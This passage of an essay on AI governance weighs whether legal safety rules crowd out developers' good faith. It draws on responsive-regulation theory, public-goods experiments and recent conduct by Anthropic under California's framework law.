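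O'Neill's criticism fits Anthropic's long safety reports, since Amodei admits that the company chooses what to include and omit. Her remedy is probably harder to apply to AI than to medicine. Doctors have shared training, a professional code and a body that can strike them off, whereas AI developers as a profession have none of these. Embedded evaluators come closest to the independent and informed judges she had in mind.

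### Protecting firms that behave well

People who worry about crowding out tend to consider only a regulator and one honest firm, leaving out the firm's competitors. Suppose careful testing costs $50 million and delays a release by a month. If customers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, the careless developer saves the money and gains a month of sales. After losing to that rival a few times, an honest leader may give up careful testing or lose her job to someone less scrupulous. A rule that makes both companies test removes the honest company's disadvantage. This argument applies directly to Karnofsky and Kaplan, who both argued that Anthropic could achieve little by stopping alone.

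Deschamps and Pénin make the same point about parents, who try to be punctual partly because they believe that other parents do. If they see others arrive late without consequences, they may stop trying. Laboratory games support this. When players can contribute to a common pot, contributions usually decline as generous players notice that others are taking advantage of them. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) found that contributions rose when players could pay to punish those who gave little, so punishment protected good faith in these games.

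This reply works only if the rule binds the dishonest firm. The rule protects nobody if the careful developer spends $50 million on proper tests while its rival passes the same audit with only well-organised paperwork.

### Starting with cooperation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator can begin by trusting a company and still be able to act if the company cheats. In their enforcement pyramid, officials start at the wide base with persuasion, then move up through warning letters, fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension, and finally loss of the licence. They move up when a firm refuses to cooperate and come back down when it reforms. Most cases should end near the base, partly because firms know how severe the top is.

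For example, an official who finds that a developer's biological tests were too short could first ask it to repeat them. If the developer refused, she could warn it formally, then fine it, then block the release. Conscientious staff would never face an accusation, and a selfish company would know that refusing would probably cost more than repeating the tests.

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found some support for the cooperative base in a study of Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But the inspectors may have trusted managers who were already planning to improve.

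A selfish firm cooperates only if it cares about its future treatment. A developer that thinks the next few months will decide the AI race may cheat now and accept years of stricter supervision later, just as the kings North and Weingast describe broke their agreements when they were fighting for survival.

The pyramid also depends on officials getting a second chance. A warning letter is no use after thieves have copied a dangerous model. Braithwaite presumes that regulators should start at the base, but lets a serious enough danger override that presumption. A regulator could therefore use persuasion for late paperwork and still block a release until the developer has repeated a crucial test.

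The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a more general defence of this order in *Republicanism* (1997). He thinks that most people in public roles don't constantly calculate their own advantage, though they will start to if honesty becomes too costly. He therefore recommends designing first for those who comply:

1. Choose suitable people and limit the options open to them before relying on punishment.
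2. Use rewards and penalties that support the reasons honest people already have, such as the respect of their colleagues.
3. Keep harsher penalties in reserve for the occasional knave.

A developer might apply this by choosing a safety chief with a record of unwelcome findings. It would publish the reasons for her decisions so that other experts could judge them, and she would face prosecution only if she falsified a result.

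Pettit's order is risky if one knave can do enormous damage. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued similarly for designing for the worst case, because the harm from bad conduct may grow much faster than the bad conduct itself. Suppose a strict rule annoys honest developers and adds $10 million a year to the cost of their mistakes, but cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The rule saves an average of $500 million a year, 50 times what it costs. But if the annoyed staff are the ones who would have noticed an unlisted danger, the rule could raise the chance of disaster. A designer can reduce that risk by applying strict controls to release and access while giving staff time and freedom to investigate what they find odd.

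### Signs among AI developers

It is too early to say whether legal duties have turned safety frameworks into minimum paperwork or strengthened safety staff. California has required developers to publish and follow a framework only since January 2026. The requirement also covers most of the leading American developers at once, so researchers have no similar group of companies without it to compare them with.

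Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after California's law took effect. A company newly bound by law to follow its own framework has an obvious reason to remove its most burdensome promises. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he gave other reasons. Even if the law influenced the timing, dropping the pledge would be ordinary legal caution. It would be crowding out only if Anthropic's staff also became less willing to do safety work that nobody required.

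Some of the companies' later conduct is evidence against the idea that legal rules severely crowd out good faith. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, and in October it gave METR far more access than California's law requires. Public pressure may explain part of this, but legal duties evidently didn't stop Anthropic from doing more than the minimum.

Frey and colleagues expect control to do more damage when people work closely together, which would be a bad sign for embedded evaluators. They also expect people to accept controls more willingly if they helped design them, as Anthropic and METR did by negotiating their terms. These effects would work against each other, and a few months of work inside the companies can't show which is larger.

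There is slightly more evidence that rules can strengthen safety staff, though it comes from a rule that a company imposed on itself. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's original policy with getting many departments to work on resistance to misuse. It gave safety staff a deadline and meant that other managers had to take their requests for help seriously. A law might do the same, but Karnofsky is describing his own employer, and Anthropic chose the policy because its leaders already cared about the problem.

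Researchers could survey safety staff anonymously every year, asking how much time they spend on tests that no rule requires and whether managers act on the results. If a new law led to longer reports but fewer of these extra tests, that would be a warning sign, though staff might also drop the extra tests because the required ones had improved.
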